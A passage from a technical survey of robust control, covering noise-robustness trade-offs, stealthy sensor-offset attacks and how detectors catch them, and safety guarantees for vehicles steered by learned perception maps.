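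Unlike the nominal LQG feedback law, the robust law for a given budget ε changes with the strength of the noise. The attacker amplifies the noise's effect on the state, so the γ that matches ε depends on the noise variance.

### Controllability and the price of robustness

In the table, the excess cost falls to roughly a quarter each time γ² doubles, so it shrinks approximately as γ⁻⁴. This is because the change in the gain shrinks as γ⁻², and the nominal cost near its minimum rises with the square of that change.

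Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, proved that this rate holds for systems with any number of state variables, provided the controller measures the whole state. Leaving out most of the constants, the excess nominal cost lies between multiples of

σ_w² η² / γ⁴ and σ_w² / (ν γ⁴),

where σ_w² is the variance of the disturbances. The number ν measures controllability, which is how easily the command can move the state in every direction. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the controllability gramian

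W = Σ Aᵗ B Bᵀ (Aᵗ)ᵀ.

If ν is small, there is at least one direction in which the command needs a lot of energy to move the state. The number η is the largest eigenvalue of a similar gramian for the loop under the nominal controller, with the disturbances as inputs instead of the command. It is large if disturbances can push the controlled system far from its target.

The upper bound shows that good controllability keeps the trade-off small, other things being equal, but not that poor controllability makes it large. In the one-variable system with γ² = 200, reducing the effect of the command to a tenth raises the excess from 0.00001 to 0.005. Reducing it to 3 per cent lowers the excess to 0.003, because a command that barely affects the state is of little use to either controller. The estimation example behaved the same way when the sensor's signal became very weak. In an unstable system,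 however, the controller has to act no matter how weak its command is.

Both bounds apply only when γ is large enough, meaning that attacks are weak enough. For the one-variable system, the upper bound requires γ² to be at least 5.8, so the theorem doesn't cover the last row of the table. The full upper bound contains an unspecified constant and high powers of several system properties, so engineers can use it to compare designs but not to predict performance. Both bounds are for a controller designed with a fixed γ. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a controller designed for a fixed attack budget depends on the same properties.

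### When the controller has only a camera

When measurements are incomplete and noisy, the controller has to estimate the state first. In the ordinary LQG problem, the designer can choose the filter and the feedback law separately. This is no longer possible with an attacker, because the best attack depends on both the current estimation error and the future control cost. The filter gain therefore has to depend on the control cost too.

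Lee and colleagues derive a controller that, like an LQG regulator, keeps a running estimate of the state and computes the command from it, but it assumes the worst-case attack when it predicts the next state. Its gains come from a set of coupled equations. If these equations have a suitable solution, the controller provably stabilises the system under the optimal attack and minimises the adversarial cost. These conditions are sufficient, so a good controller might exist even where they fail.

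Lee and colleagues know of no method that provably converges to the solution of the equations. They start from the Kalman gains and update each group of unknowns in turn, which they say works well in practice.

They rely on simulations for this full problem and prove no bounds on its trade-off. Their theorems cover control with the whole state measured and estimation with no control, but not the two combined.

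### Two kinds of difficulty in one loop

The first simulation uses the position-and-speed system from the estimation experiments. At each step the position changes by ρ times the speed, and the command changes only the speed. If ρ is small, the command takes a long time to move the position, and the speed takes a long time to show up in the measured position. Over two steps, the controllability and observability gramians have the same smallest eigenvalue, which is 0.38 for ρ = 1 and 0.011 for ρ = 0.15.

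Lee and colleagues simulated control with the whole state measured, prediction from position measurements, and control from position measurements. They designed controllers and predictors for attack budgets from 0 to 0.1 and tested each with no attack and with a budget of 0.1. In all three settings, a smaller ρ raised the costs with and without an attack and widened the trade-off between them. They conclude that poor controllability and poor observability compound each other in control from position measurements.

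One reason to expect this is that, in the LQG problem, the amount an estimation error adds to the cost depends on how hard the system is to control. Suppose a one-variable system has a state that grows by a tenth at each step, and the cost is x² + u². Each unit of error variance then adds 1.4 to the average cost if the command has full effect, but 6.4 if its effect is a tenth as large. If a robust filter increases the error variance by the same amount in both cases, the average cost rises more than four times as much in the second.

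The simulation can't measure how strong this effect is. A single number, ρ, controls both difficulties, so they always change together. The costs in the three settings aren't comparable either, since one of them is a prediction error. To find out whether the two effects add or multiply, one would have to weaken the command and the sensor separately.

### The pole-balancing experiments

Lee and colleagues then returned to Leong and Doyle's pole, with a 1-kilogram cart, a 0.1-kilogram pole, ℓ = 1 metre and some friction. The camera measures the position of one point below the weight. Random noise of variance 1 and an attacker with a budget of 0.125 both act on the force that drives the cart, so a typical push from the attacker is about a third as strong as a random one.

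They linearised the pole's motion about the upright position and designed controllers for budgets between 0 and 0.125. The lower the watched point, the more severe the trade-off between nominal and adversarial cost. This agrees with their bounds for estimation, because a lower point makes the state less observable. The attacker in this experiment pushes the cart and does not interfere with the camera. The choice of watched point still affects robustness, because the controller can detect the pushes only through the measurements.

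A separate experiment had no attacker. It used the full nonlinear equations of the pole and very small random forces (standard deviation 0.002), with the watched point at 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95 metres. The robust controller, designed this time for attacks of up to 0.015 on every state variable and measurement, had a much lower cost than the LQG regulator at all three heights. The gap grew as the watched point moved down. A mixed controller, which minimised the average cost subject to a limit on the worst case, did about as well as the robust one.

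The controller designed for attacks beat the LQG regulator even when the only disturbance was random noise. The LQG regulator is optimal under such noise only if its model is correct, and here the model was slightly wrong. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the linearisation. The approximation of continuous time by steps of 0.04 seconds may also have contributed. If friction is ignored, this approximation makes an uncontrolled tilt grow by 13.3 per cent per step instead of the true 14.2. An error of that size is enough to destabilise Doyle's regulator.

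This result weakens the idea that designers give up nominal performance to gain robustness. That tradeoff holds in the model used for the design, but on the real machine the robust controller can be more robust and also perform better if the optimal one has a small stability margin. The evidence comes from a single system with three watched points, all close to the weight, where the task is still fairly easy. Without delay or friction, the lower bound on noise amplification is 1.6 at 0.95 metres and 2.4 at 0.85 metres.

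### Controllers learned from images

Learned controllers are subject to the same limits, however they are trained. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* that as long as the pole stays nearly upright, the bound on noise amplification holds for every possible controller, including nonlinear ones such as a neural network that receives only the position of the watched point. The bound does not predict how much data the network needs or how close it will come to the limit, so they tested both in simulation.

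Their simulated camera faces the cart head-on and measures its distance. They hid the top of the pole so that the highest visible point was 1, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres above the cart. With a time step of 0.02 seconds, the lower bound on noise amplification at these heights is 1, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively. For a light pole and much lower visible points, the bound is roughly 4ℓ/ℓ₀, so it doubles each time the height ℓ₀ halves.

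They also varied the quality of perception by giving the controller the true distance of the watched point, an estimate from a depth image, or an estimate from a colour image. For each height and image type, they trained a network on 40,000 labelled images. The typical error was 0.03 per cent of the range for depth images and 0.25 per cent for colour images. If the range covers all the positions allowed in the simulation, these errors are about half a millimetre and 4 millimetres.

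Xu and colleagues used classical engineering for one family of controllers. They pushed the cart at random, fitted a linear model to the recorded motion, and designed an H-infinity controller for that model. They used reinforcement learning for the other family. Each trial lasted up to 10 seconds and ended early if the cart moved more than 60 centimetres from the centre or the pole tilted more than 15 degrees.

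Both families needed more training data and performed worse in the end when less of the pole was visible or the images were worse. Sensing noise also did more harm when more of the pole was hidden, as the theory predicts for a loop that amplifies noise more strongly. The networks' percentage errors were the same at every height, so the four perception systems for colour images looked equally good on test error and differed only when they were part of a control loop.

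The results agree with the theory on the direction of the effects. The bound limits the worst response to noise, and no theorem yet connects that bound to the number of training examples. The study covers naturally occurring perception errors on one simulated task, so it has no direct bearing on attacks.

The bound applies because the perception system in these experiments reduces each image to a single distance. The visible part of the pole also contains information about the tilt. A perception map that estimated the positions of two points instead of one could pass that information to the controller, revealing the hidden motion. The delay and the speed of the fall would still limit the controller, but for this pole, adding a second measurement would probably help more than reducing the error in the first.

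## Steady sensor offsets and undetected attacks

A filter can't average out a steady offset, such as one caused by a knocked camera. The calculations below add a constant offset b to the measurements and vary the filter gain and sensor quality. They give the estimation error that remains once the filter has settled, and the chance that an anomaly detector raises an alarm. The work on attacks that follows considers an informed attacker who supplies false readings, and measures how far the machine can stray before any detector could reveal the attack.

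### How much of an offset reaches the estimate

In the one-variable system, the offset enters the error equation in the place of the measurement noise. The average error e stops changing when

e = a(1 − K) e − K b,

so the estimate ends up wrong by

K b / (1 − a(1 − K)).

The innovation then averages b(1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − K)). The table gives both for a state that shrinks by 10% per step, one that stays constant, and one that grows by 10% per step.

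| a | Error, K = 0.597 | Error, K = 0.3 | Mean innovation, K = 0.597 | Mean innovation, K = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94b | 0.81b | 0.16b | 0.27b |
| 1 | b | b | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.07b | 1.30b | −0.18b | −0.43b |

For a = 0.9, lowering the gain from 0.597 to 0.3 cuts the sensitivity to random noise by 64 per cent but the error from an offset by only 13 per cent. The lower-gain filter also has more random error even without an offset, so its total mean squared error is smaller only if the offset exceeds 1.29 times the standard deviation of the noise.

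For a = 1, the whole offset eventually reaches the estimate at any positive gain. A low gain only delays it briefly. With K = 0.3, 97 per cent of the offset is in the estimate after ten steps, which is a third of a second for a camera taking 30 images a second. The low-gain filter also has a larger random error (a variance of 1.14 instead of 0.62), so it is worse for every permanent offset.

If the state grows by itself, a lower gain makes the error from a steady offset larger, because each prediction magnifies the previous error and the lower gain corrects less of it. For a = 1.1, the gain least sensitive to random noise is 0.174, which turns an offset of b into an error of 1.9b.

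The middle row of the table matters most for vehicles. A state with a = 1 is an integrator, which adds up its inputs and doesn't return to zero by itself. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) points out that integrators arise naturally in mechanics, since the position of a rigid body responds to a force through two of them. A car's lateral position is likewise an integrator, driven by the car's heading. If the camera places the car 20 centimetres too far to the left, the controller steers until the estimated offset from the lane centre is zero, and the car drives 20 centimetres to the right of the centre. The predictions agree with the measurements, so the innovations look normal.

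Ramstedt simulated false measurements in the control system of a device moving in a plane. A Kalman filter and a simpler observer protected the system when the injected signal was zero-mean noise, but Ramstedt couldn't show through simulation that they did the same for a constant bias.

One standard remedy for a drifting sensor is to add the offset as a state variable and let the filter estimate it. This fails with a = 1 and a single sensor, because the measurements contain only the sum of position and offset. A car at the lane centre with a camera offset of 20 centimetres would produce the same readings, under the same steering commands, as a car 20 centimetres to the side with an accurate camera.

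### Detecting an offset from the innovation

An anomaly detector normally monitors the innovation, because its variance is known when the filter's model is correct. The common chi-squared detector divides the squared innovation by that variance and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. With one sensor, the result averages 1 in normal operation. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) notes that, if the noise is Gaussian, the threshold determines the false-alarm rate exactly. No threshold eliminates false alarms, since Gaussian noise has no upper limit. A threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms at 5 per cent of the steps, and even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean one about every seven seconds at 30 images a second.

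A more accurate sensor can help the defender detect an offset. When an offset begins, all of it appears in the innovation, because the prediction was made before it started. The offset is easier to notice if the innovations are normally small. In the one-variable system with a = 0.9, improving the sensor from R = 1 to R = 0.1 lowers the innovation variance from 2.48 to 1.17. The next table shows what happens after a sudden offset of 3, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

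| | R = 1 | R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation variance | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| Chance of an alarm at onset | 48% | 79% |
| Mean innovation once settled | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Chance of an alarm per step once settled | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, prove that among all filters with a constant gain, the Kalman filter makes an offset easiest to detect at onset, whichever sensors the offset affects. This is because the Kalman filter has the smallest innovation covariance.

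The better sensor's advantage doesn't last, because its filter has a higher gain, so the estimate absorbs more of the offset and less remains in the innovation. After the filter has settled, the offset raises the chance of an alarm from a single innovation only from 5 to 6 per cent with either sensor. The detector has to distinguish a constant offset from slow movements of the state, which a better camera doesn't reduce.

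A detector can also add up innovations over time. For a = 0.9, the offset shifts the average of 100 innovations by three of that average's standard deviations. This is easy to detect and takes about three seconds of images. For a = 1, the shift disappears after the first few steps. Suppose the offset is as large as the original sensor's noise (b = 1), and the detector knows when it would begin and in which direction. With false alarms at 5 per cent, the best such detector would catch the offset with probability 16 per cent for R = 1 and 23 per cent for R = 0.1, however long the offset lasts. Dong and Teixeira call this combination of a vanishing innovation and a lasting effect "integrator vulnerability".

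### Choosing the gain for detection

If the Kalman gain is best at onset but poor later, a designer might choose another gain for the detector. In the one-variable system with a = 0.9 and R = 1, the cautious filter's gain of 0.3 raises the settled chance of an alarm for the same offset from 6.0 to 7.7 per cent. This benefit is small, and at onset the cautious filter is slightly less likely than the Kalman filter to raise an alarm.

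Dong and Teixeira calculate such gains for systems with many sensors. They choose the gain that makes the least detectable offset as detectable as possible, considering only offsets that do at least a given amount of damage. They tested the method on a simulated building with six rooms and five temperature sensors, three of which the attacker controlled. With the Kalman filter, the least detectable offset set off an alarm at onset, but the detector's output soon fell back below the threshold and stayed there. A randomly chosen offset with the same impact kept the output above the threshold. The redesigned detectors' outputs stayed above the threshold even for the offsets hardest for them to detect.

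When the offset grew slowly, the redesigned detectors raised an alarm after 25 to 29 steps on average, compared with 44 for the Kalman filter, but they also raised more false alarms when the model was wrong. All three had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent with a perfect model. With model errors of 20 per cent, the rate rose to 4 per cent for the Kalman filter and 8 per cent for the detector designed for lasting offsets.

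The benefit depends on the detector testing one moment at a time. The innovations of any stable filter can be computed from those of the Kalman filter, so a detector that used the complete sequence would do equally well with either filter. In the same simulation, a method that combined the Kalman filter with a window of past innovations eventually detected the offset reliably, though with more delay. The design for lasting offsets also requires a system without integrators, so it cannot be used for a car's lateral position.

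*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) calculates the largest steady displacement that an offset can cause without triggering the detector's alarm, and gives an exact condition for the system to remain in its safe region. This kind of analysis applies to one particular detector, and a defender could install a better one.

### Stealth against every detector

Khazraei and colleagues define stealthiness without assuming a particular detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm under attack than in normal operation, so a defender can do no better than guess. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector outperforms guessing by more than ε at any time after the attack begins.

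A sufficient condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how different the probability distribution of the readings under attack is from the normal one. The attack is ε-stealthy if

D ≤ log [ 1 / (1 − ε²) ].

The divergence covers all the readings, so it can grow as the attack continues. Some earlier definitions limited only its growth per step, which allows a defender who watches long enough to detect the attack. Under the stricter definition, in the one-variable system with a = 1 and R = 1, a permanent offset of a tenth of the noise's standard deviation is ε-stealthy for ε = 0.05. The offset also does little harm, since it moves the state by no more than the size of the offset. Khazraei and colleagues ask when an attack can be stealthy and still move the system arbitrarily far.

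Khazraei and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's dynamics and architecture, has all the computing power he needs, and can replace the images that reach the controller. He may also have to falsify the other sensors, and there is no limit on the size of the changes. He doesn't need to know the noise statistics or the perception network. They say that physical interference with a sensor, such as shining a laser at a lidar, may not be enough for this kind of attack, so the attacker needs access to the vehicle's software or internal communications.

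If a linear plant with a linear controller is unstable without control and the perception errors are small enough, an attacker can move the state as far as they like while staying close to undetectable. The plant's instability is the main condition. Nonlinear plants have further conditions, which depend on the controller and on whether the attacker has a good running estimate of the true state. Without that estimate, the attacker must accept a higher risk of detection to cause a larger deviation.

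These conditions are all sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. For linear systems, *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions. They require a growing motion that the attacker can excite without it appearing in the outputs. Without such a motion, the error that an undetected attack can cause is bounded, though the bound can still be uncomfortably large, as in the example by Stafström and colleagues.

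### Why good control can hide an attack

Khazraei and colleagues find that a system is more vulnerable if the plant diverges faster without control and if the controlled system converges faster to its target.

The first effect is that a faster-diverging plant leaves the safe region sooner once its controller is misled, so a detector has less time to collect evidence. A deviation that grows by 10 per cent per step takes 73 steps to grow a thousandfold, while one that grows by 20 per cent per step takes 38.

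Fast convergence also makes attacks harder to detect. A detector compares the readings it receives with those of normal operation. In a loop that converges quickly, any small irregularity in the readings soon dies out, leaving little to detect. Meanwhile, the controller responds correctly to readings that no longer describe the real machine. Khazraei and colleagues prove this link for nonlinear plants. They say that with a linear plant and a linear controller, an attacker can design an effective and stealthy attack without regard to the controller, although the convergence rate still appears in their bound on ε.

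This claim differs from the 2020 theorem, which compares filter gains under random noise. Khazraei and colleagues consider deliberate attacks and compare how quickly the controlled machine settles. In both of their simulations, a neural network computes the control command directly from the image and another sensor's reading, and only the anomaly detector uses the Kalman filter. Lowering a filter gain to make the estimate less sensitive to rain wouldn't address the problem they describe.

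Making the controller worse would not be much of a defense. A car that wandered in its lane would perform badly on every drive, and it might be no harder to attack, because the conditions are sufficient for a successful attack but not necessary.

Khazraei and colleagues similarly conclude that a large perception error improves resilience, though they note that it also degrades normal control. They base this on their stealth guarantee, which weakens as the largest error of the perception map grows. The conclusion about resilience seems too strong, because an attack can lose its guarantee of stealth and still go undetected. The map's error differs between the true state and the state shown in the false images, and the proof can't rule out that this difference reveals the attack. Random sensor noise has the opposite effect in the same formula, because more of it makes the attack harder to distinguish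 from normal operation.

### The pendulum and the car

The first simulation was of a pendulum balanced about a fixed pivot, with a camera measuring its angle and a separate sensor measuring its angular velocity. The attack drove the pendulum into the unsafe region in every case shown. When the attacker's estimate of the true state was accurate to within 0.05, the detector's innovations were about as large as without an attack. They were larger when the estimate was less accurate. An attacker who knew only the pendulum's dynamics also succeeded, and the innovations stayed at their normal level.

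In the second, false camera images and heading readings made the lane-keeping car described earlier leave the lane centre to the left or right. Khazraei and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with a chi-squared detector and with a CUSUM detector, which accumulates evidence over time. Both had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and neither raised more alarms during the attack than before it.

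The car doesn't quite fit the theory, because the proof for linear plants relies on a motion that grows exponentially, and the linearised car has none. A constant heading error moves the car sideways at a steady speed, so its displacement grows only in proportion to time. The car is still vulnerable because it contains integrators, like the system with a = 1, and a steady drift eventually takes it out of its lane. In checking the theorem's condition, the paper also gives a value of 0.0106 against a limit of 0.032, but its other numbers put that value at about 0.032, so the car is at the edge of the condition.

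These simulations confirm that such attacks can work against two standard detectors when the attacker fully knows the system. The claim about all detectors depends on the proofs. The simulations don't compare faster and slower controllers, so they don't show how much good control helps the attacker in practice.

### Independent and protected sensors

The attacker in both simulations had to falsify the second sensor as well as the camera, so a sensor he could not falsify would help against such attacks. If the one-variable system with a = 1 has a second, independent sensor of the same quality (R = 1), and the first has an offset of 1, the error in the estimate falls to half the offset. More importantly, the difference between the two readings averages 1 for as long as the offset lasts. After 30 images, the average difference is almost four standard deviations from zero, whereas with one sensor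 the evidence never reached one standard deviation.

Even a protected sensor with a noise variance of 25 would reveal the same offset in about ten seconds. Until then, 96 per cent of the offset reaches the estimate, because the Kalman filter minimises the error under nominal conditions and so gives the accurate sensor 96 per cent of the weight. Equal weights would reduce that share to 50 per cent but raise the noise variance of the combined measurement from 0.96 to 6.5. Accuracy does conflict with robustness to an offset here, in how the filter divides its weight between the sensors.

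If two sensors' readings differ, one of the sensors is wrong, but the designer can't tell which without knowing that one is protected or having a third for comparison. This agrees with Mo and Murray's result on corrupted sensors.

Some recent defences rely on a protected set of sensors. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and can imitate its normal behaviour. The defender's model uses only measurements from the secure sensors, and their noise must stay within known limits. If the attacker reaches those sensors too, the defender can no longer rely on the model. Other active methods add small known disturbances to the commands or change the system's dynamics, so that false readings no longer match the machine's response. Dong and Teixeira list these as ways to expose attacks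 that a passive detector would miss.

Adding unprotected sensors is less reliable. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) concludes that combining sensors makes simple attacks harder but can still fail against a well-designed one. It cites Nashimoto and colleagues, who corrupted a Kalman filter's estimate of inclination by interfering with all three of its sensors. The sensors also have to measure the same thing. According to *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025), false lidar data can go unnoticed if it is consistent with an unattacked camera image, which contains little information about distance.

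Engineers can also protect the sensor physically. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reviews shielding and electronic filters as defenses against interference from sound, light or radio waves. In one experiment with headsets, a filter reduced the injected signal by 40 decibels, or to a hundredth of its amplitude, while letting ordinary audio through. Filters may not work for the tiny mechanical sensors that measure motion. Neither shielding nor filters help when an attacker changes the data after the sensor has recorded it, as in the work of Khazraei and colleagues, or when a camera has been knocked out of position.

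Protecting data in transit requires encryption and authentication, which have drawbacks. In *Model Based Impact Analysis and Security Measure Allocation for Control Systems*, Milošević (2018) warns that encryption can add enough delay on slow hardware to make a control loop unstable. He adds that industrial control systems last for decades, often contain equipment that its makers no longer support, and can't easily be stopped for an update. Since protecting everything at once may be impossible, he calculates which combinations of weaknesses would do the most damage and looks for the cheapest set of measures that removes them. For systems that only monitor a process, he shows how to compute exactly the largest effect of a constant offset.

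## Safety guarantees for a vehicle steered by a learned perception map

A learned perception map makes errors even on genuine images. Several groups have treated these errors as the perturbation and proved that a vehicle stays safe as long as the errors stay below a known bound. The designer varies the controller or the training data, and the outcome is how far the vehicle strays from its route or whether it leaves a set of safe states. In this section, accuracy means that the map's largest error over a whole region of states is small, which is a much stronger requirement than a small average error.

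### An error bound that grows with distance from the training data

Dean and colleagues assume that the designer knows the vehicle's linear dynamics and that each image depends only on the vehicle's state. They describe the quality of the map with two numbers. R₀ is its largest error at the states in the training data, and S is the most that the error can grow per unit of distance from the nearest of those states. Within a radius r of the training data, then,

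error ≤ R₀ + S × distance.

With R₀ = 5 centimetres and S = 0.2, the map may be wrong by up to 15 centimetres when the vehicle is half a metre from the nearest training state.

The designer can measure R₀ from the training data but has to estimate S. Dean and colleagues collect a second set of images around each training state and take the steepest growth in error that they observe. The true maximum may lie between the samples, so they add a margin. If samples at most ε apart give a slope Ŝ, then

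S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ,

where L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and the steepest growth occurs at least a distance τ from the training state. For example, with Ŝ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 metres, τ = 0.5 metres and L = 0.5, the safe value of S is 0.34. The designer doesn't know L or τ either, so the guarantee always depends on some assumption about smoothness that the data can't confirm.

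Sampling also requires many more images as the number of dimensions grows. At a spacing of a tenth of the radius, the method needs about 100 images per training state for two position coordinates, and about 1,000 if it also covers the heading.

### How map error and loop amplification multiply

The map is reliable only near the training data, and the controller keeps the vehicle near that data only if the map is reliable. The main theorem gives conditions under which this circular argument is valid.

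Let Φ be the amplification of the loop, meaning the largest deviation of the state that measurement errors of size 1 or less can cause. (This is the norm ‖Φ_xe‖ in the paper. It includes the effect of any linear filter in the controller.) Let N be the largest distance from the training data that the vehicle would reach with perfect measurements. Then

distance ≤ N + Φ × error.

Substituting the bound on the map's error and solving for the distance gives

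distance ≤ (N + Φ R₀) / (1 − SΦ).

The product SΦ matters most. A measurement error of 1 centimetre can move the vehicle by Φ centimetres, which can increase the map's error by SΦ centimetres, which moves the vehicle again. If SΦ is below 1, these contributions add up to a factor of 1/(1 − SΦ). If it is 1 or more, the sum is infinite. The error bound holds only within the radius r, so the distance must also stay below r. This gives the theorem's closed-loop condition:

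Φ ≤ (1 − N/r) / (S + R₀/r).

A one-variable example shows how quickly the bound grows. Suppose the state grows by a tenth at each step without control, and the controller subtracts 0.3 times the measured position. Then Φ is 1.5. Disturbances move the vehicle by up to 6 centimetres per step, so N is 30 centimetres. The training data come from the target position, with R₀ = 5 centimetres and r = 1 metre.

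| Slope S | SΦ | Largest distance | Largest map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.54 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.94 m | 0.43 m |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In the last row, the formula gives a distance of 3.75 metres, far beyond the metre within which the error bound holds.

The last column uses the bound (SN + R₀)/(1 − SΦ), which follows from the same two inequalities. The printed theorem has N instead of SN, so its bound is valid but loose if S is below 1 and too small if S is above 1. The closed-loop condition is correct.

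A designer can reduce Φ by changing the controller. In the example, raising the feedback gain from 0.3 to 1.1 lowers Φ to 1.1 and N to 6 centimetres. The condition then holds even for S = 0.6, and the largest distance is 34 centimetres, but each reading changes the command almost four times as much. No linear controller can reduce Φ below 1.1 for this system, by the same argument used to derive the limit on noise amplification for the balanced pole.

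For a stable system, the best direction to adjust the gain can reverse. If the state shrinks by a tenth at each step without control, the same kind of controller with gain k (up to 0.9) has Φ = k/(k + 0.1), so a lower gain makes the loop less sensitive to errors in the map.

### Is the condition too cautious?

Arguments of this kind are often conservative, because they assume that every error pushes in the worst direction. Dean and colleagues prove that for some systems the condition can't be relaxed, because some map with SΦ = 1 already prevents the vehicle from settling at its target.

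The example with gain 0.3 is such a system. If the map reports a third of the true distance from the target, its error has a slope of two thirds and SΦ is exactly 1. The controller subtracts a tenth of the position, which only just cancels the natural growth. A slightly worse map would make the vehicle diverge. This is a scale error like the one in Doyle's plant.

But if the map overstates the distance by two thirds, SΦ is also 1, and the vehicle returns to its target faster than with a correct map. The theorem's result is the same for both cases because S limits only the size of the error. The theorem is therefore exact for the worst map with a given slope but may be far too conservative for a particular map.

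The condition also limits the choice of route. When the vehicle follows moving waypoints, three quantities must add up to no more than r: the map's error amplified by the loop, the vehicle's lag behind the waypoints, and the distance of the planned route from the training data. With S = 0.2 and the original controller, the first takes up 37.5 centimetres of the metre available. A more accurate map, with S = 0.1, would take up 22.5 centimetres, so the designer could use faster waypoints or a route farther from the training data.

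### The simulations

Dean and colleagues tested the design on two kinds of images. The simple ones were 64-by-64-pixel pictures of a blurry white circle on a black background, and a linear map estimated the circle's position. The others were 800-by-600-pixel dashboard views from CARLA. For these they used a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and a visual odometry system that matched features in each new image to a database of about 200 images.

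Dean and colleagues compared their robust controllers with an LQG regulator and an L₁ controller. An L₁ controller minimises the largest deviation under bounded errors, but this one did not allow for errors that grow as the vehicle leaves the training data. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers kept the vehicle within a bounded distance of the training data, while the other two let it drift away until the perception map failed. This difference is the clearest evidence in the paper, which plots the tracking errors without stating their values.

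The L₁ controller's failure suggests that designing for bounded worst-case errors isn't enough if the bound ignores the vehicle's position. The theory doesn't cover the visual odometry result, because feature matching can fail suddenly, which violates the smoothness assumption. However, no such failure occurred under the robust controller.

The simulated vehicle followed the same linear equations that the designer had used, in which the command changed the vehicle's velocity and the velocity changed its position. The tests therefore do not show how the method handles tyres, actuator delays or a wrong model.

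### When a more accurate map improves control

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht keep the controller fixed and improve the map. A certainty-equivalent controller treats the map's output as if it were exact. If the map's error is at most ε at every state in the region where the vehicle operates, then

extra cost ≤ ε × (sensitivity of the loop to measurement errors).

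The extra cost is measured against the same controller with perfect perception. Cost means the largest weighted deviation or command over the whole run. Halving ε halves the bound. The errors must also be small enough that the vehicle can't leave the region, which is a simpler form of the closed-loop condition above.

The theorem requires the bound to hold at every state, and an example in the paper shows why. A one-dimensional unstable vehicle has a perception map that is perfect throughout its operating region except at one point, where it outputs zero. The map also outputs zero everywhere outside the region. The mean squared error over the region is zero because a single point has no weight in the average, and a randomly drawn test set would almost certainly miss the fault. But a particular sequence of waypoints brings the vehicle to that point, the controller fails to correct its position,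 and the vehicle reaches the edge of the region. From there every output is zero and the vehicle diverges.

Bounding the error everywhere takes a lot of data. Dean and Recht collect training images by driving the vehicle evenly over the region, then estimate position by averaging the labels of similar images. With T images and p measured quantities, their bound on the extra control cost shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(p + 4). Halving the bound therefore takes about 64 times as much data for two position coordinates and about 128 times as much for three measured quantities.

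Their simulations show how gaps in the training images can destabilise a drone. They trained the maps on about 2,000 images from circular paths. A drone with a downward-facing camera then followed an ellipse with half-widths of 38 and 40 metres, which lay within the sampled area. When they reduced the smaller half-width to 32 metres, the drone entered a poorly sampled area, its position errors grew, and it lost stability. It briefly recognised its surroundings again but did not recover.

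A simulated car failed even on a route that stayed inside the sampled positions, because the training images didn't cover enough headings at each position. A SLAM system, which builds a map of its surroundings while driving, followed the same route. It wasn't limited to the original training images, since it added new ones to its database as it went.

### Why this is compatible with the accuracy trade-off

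The certainty-equivalent result is consistent with the 2020 theorem that more accurate filters are more sensitive to added noise, because Dean and Recht compare two maps in the same loop, whereas Al Makdah and colleagues compare filter gains for the same sensor. The result also assumes that ε limits the error at every state during operation and that nobody corrupts the images after the designer has measured ε. A new source of error would make the bound invalid.

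The trade-off returns if the designer raises the gain in response to the better map, as it did with the better camera in fog. In the stable one-variable system, disturbances are up to 10 centimetres per step and the controller subtracts k times the measured position. The largest deviation is then (0.1 + kε)/(k + 0.1) metres.

| Gain k | Largest deviation, ε = 0.5 m | Largest deviation, ε = 2 m |
|---|---|---|
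| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.3 | 0.63 m | 1.75 m |
| 0.9 | 0.55 m | 1.90 m |

A designer who trusts the half-metre bound would choose the gain of 0.9. If bad weather then raises the error to 2 metres, that controller does worse than one that ignores the camera.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) describes a similar pattern when the learned component is the model of the vehicle's dynamics. A controller that treats the learned model as exact improves quickly with more data, but it is "much more sensitive to estimation error" than a robust controller.

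### Barrier functions with a margin for perception error

The results so far keep a vehicle near its training data, which isn't always what safety requires. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) guarantee that the vehicle stays inside a safe set chosen by the designer. Their method also works for nonlinear vehicles whose equations are known.

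A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero as the vehicle approaches the edge:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At each moment, a safety filter takes the command from an ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible to satisfy this condition. (This filter changes commands, not state estimates.)

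The calculation needs the true state, and the controller has only the estimate x̂. If the estimate can be wrong by up to ε, Dean, Taylor and colleagues require a margin:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ ε (c₁ + c₂ |u|), evaluated at x̂.

The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how much the left side of the condition can change when the state changes. c₂ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state, because a strong command based on a wrong state estimate can then do more harm. If the condition holds throughout the safe set, the vehicle never leaves that set.

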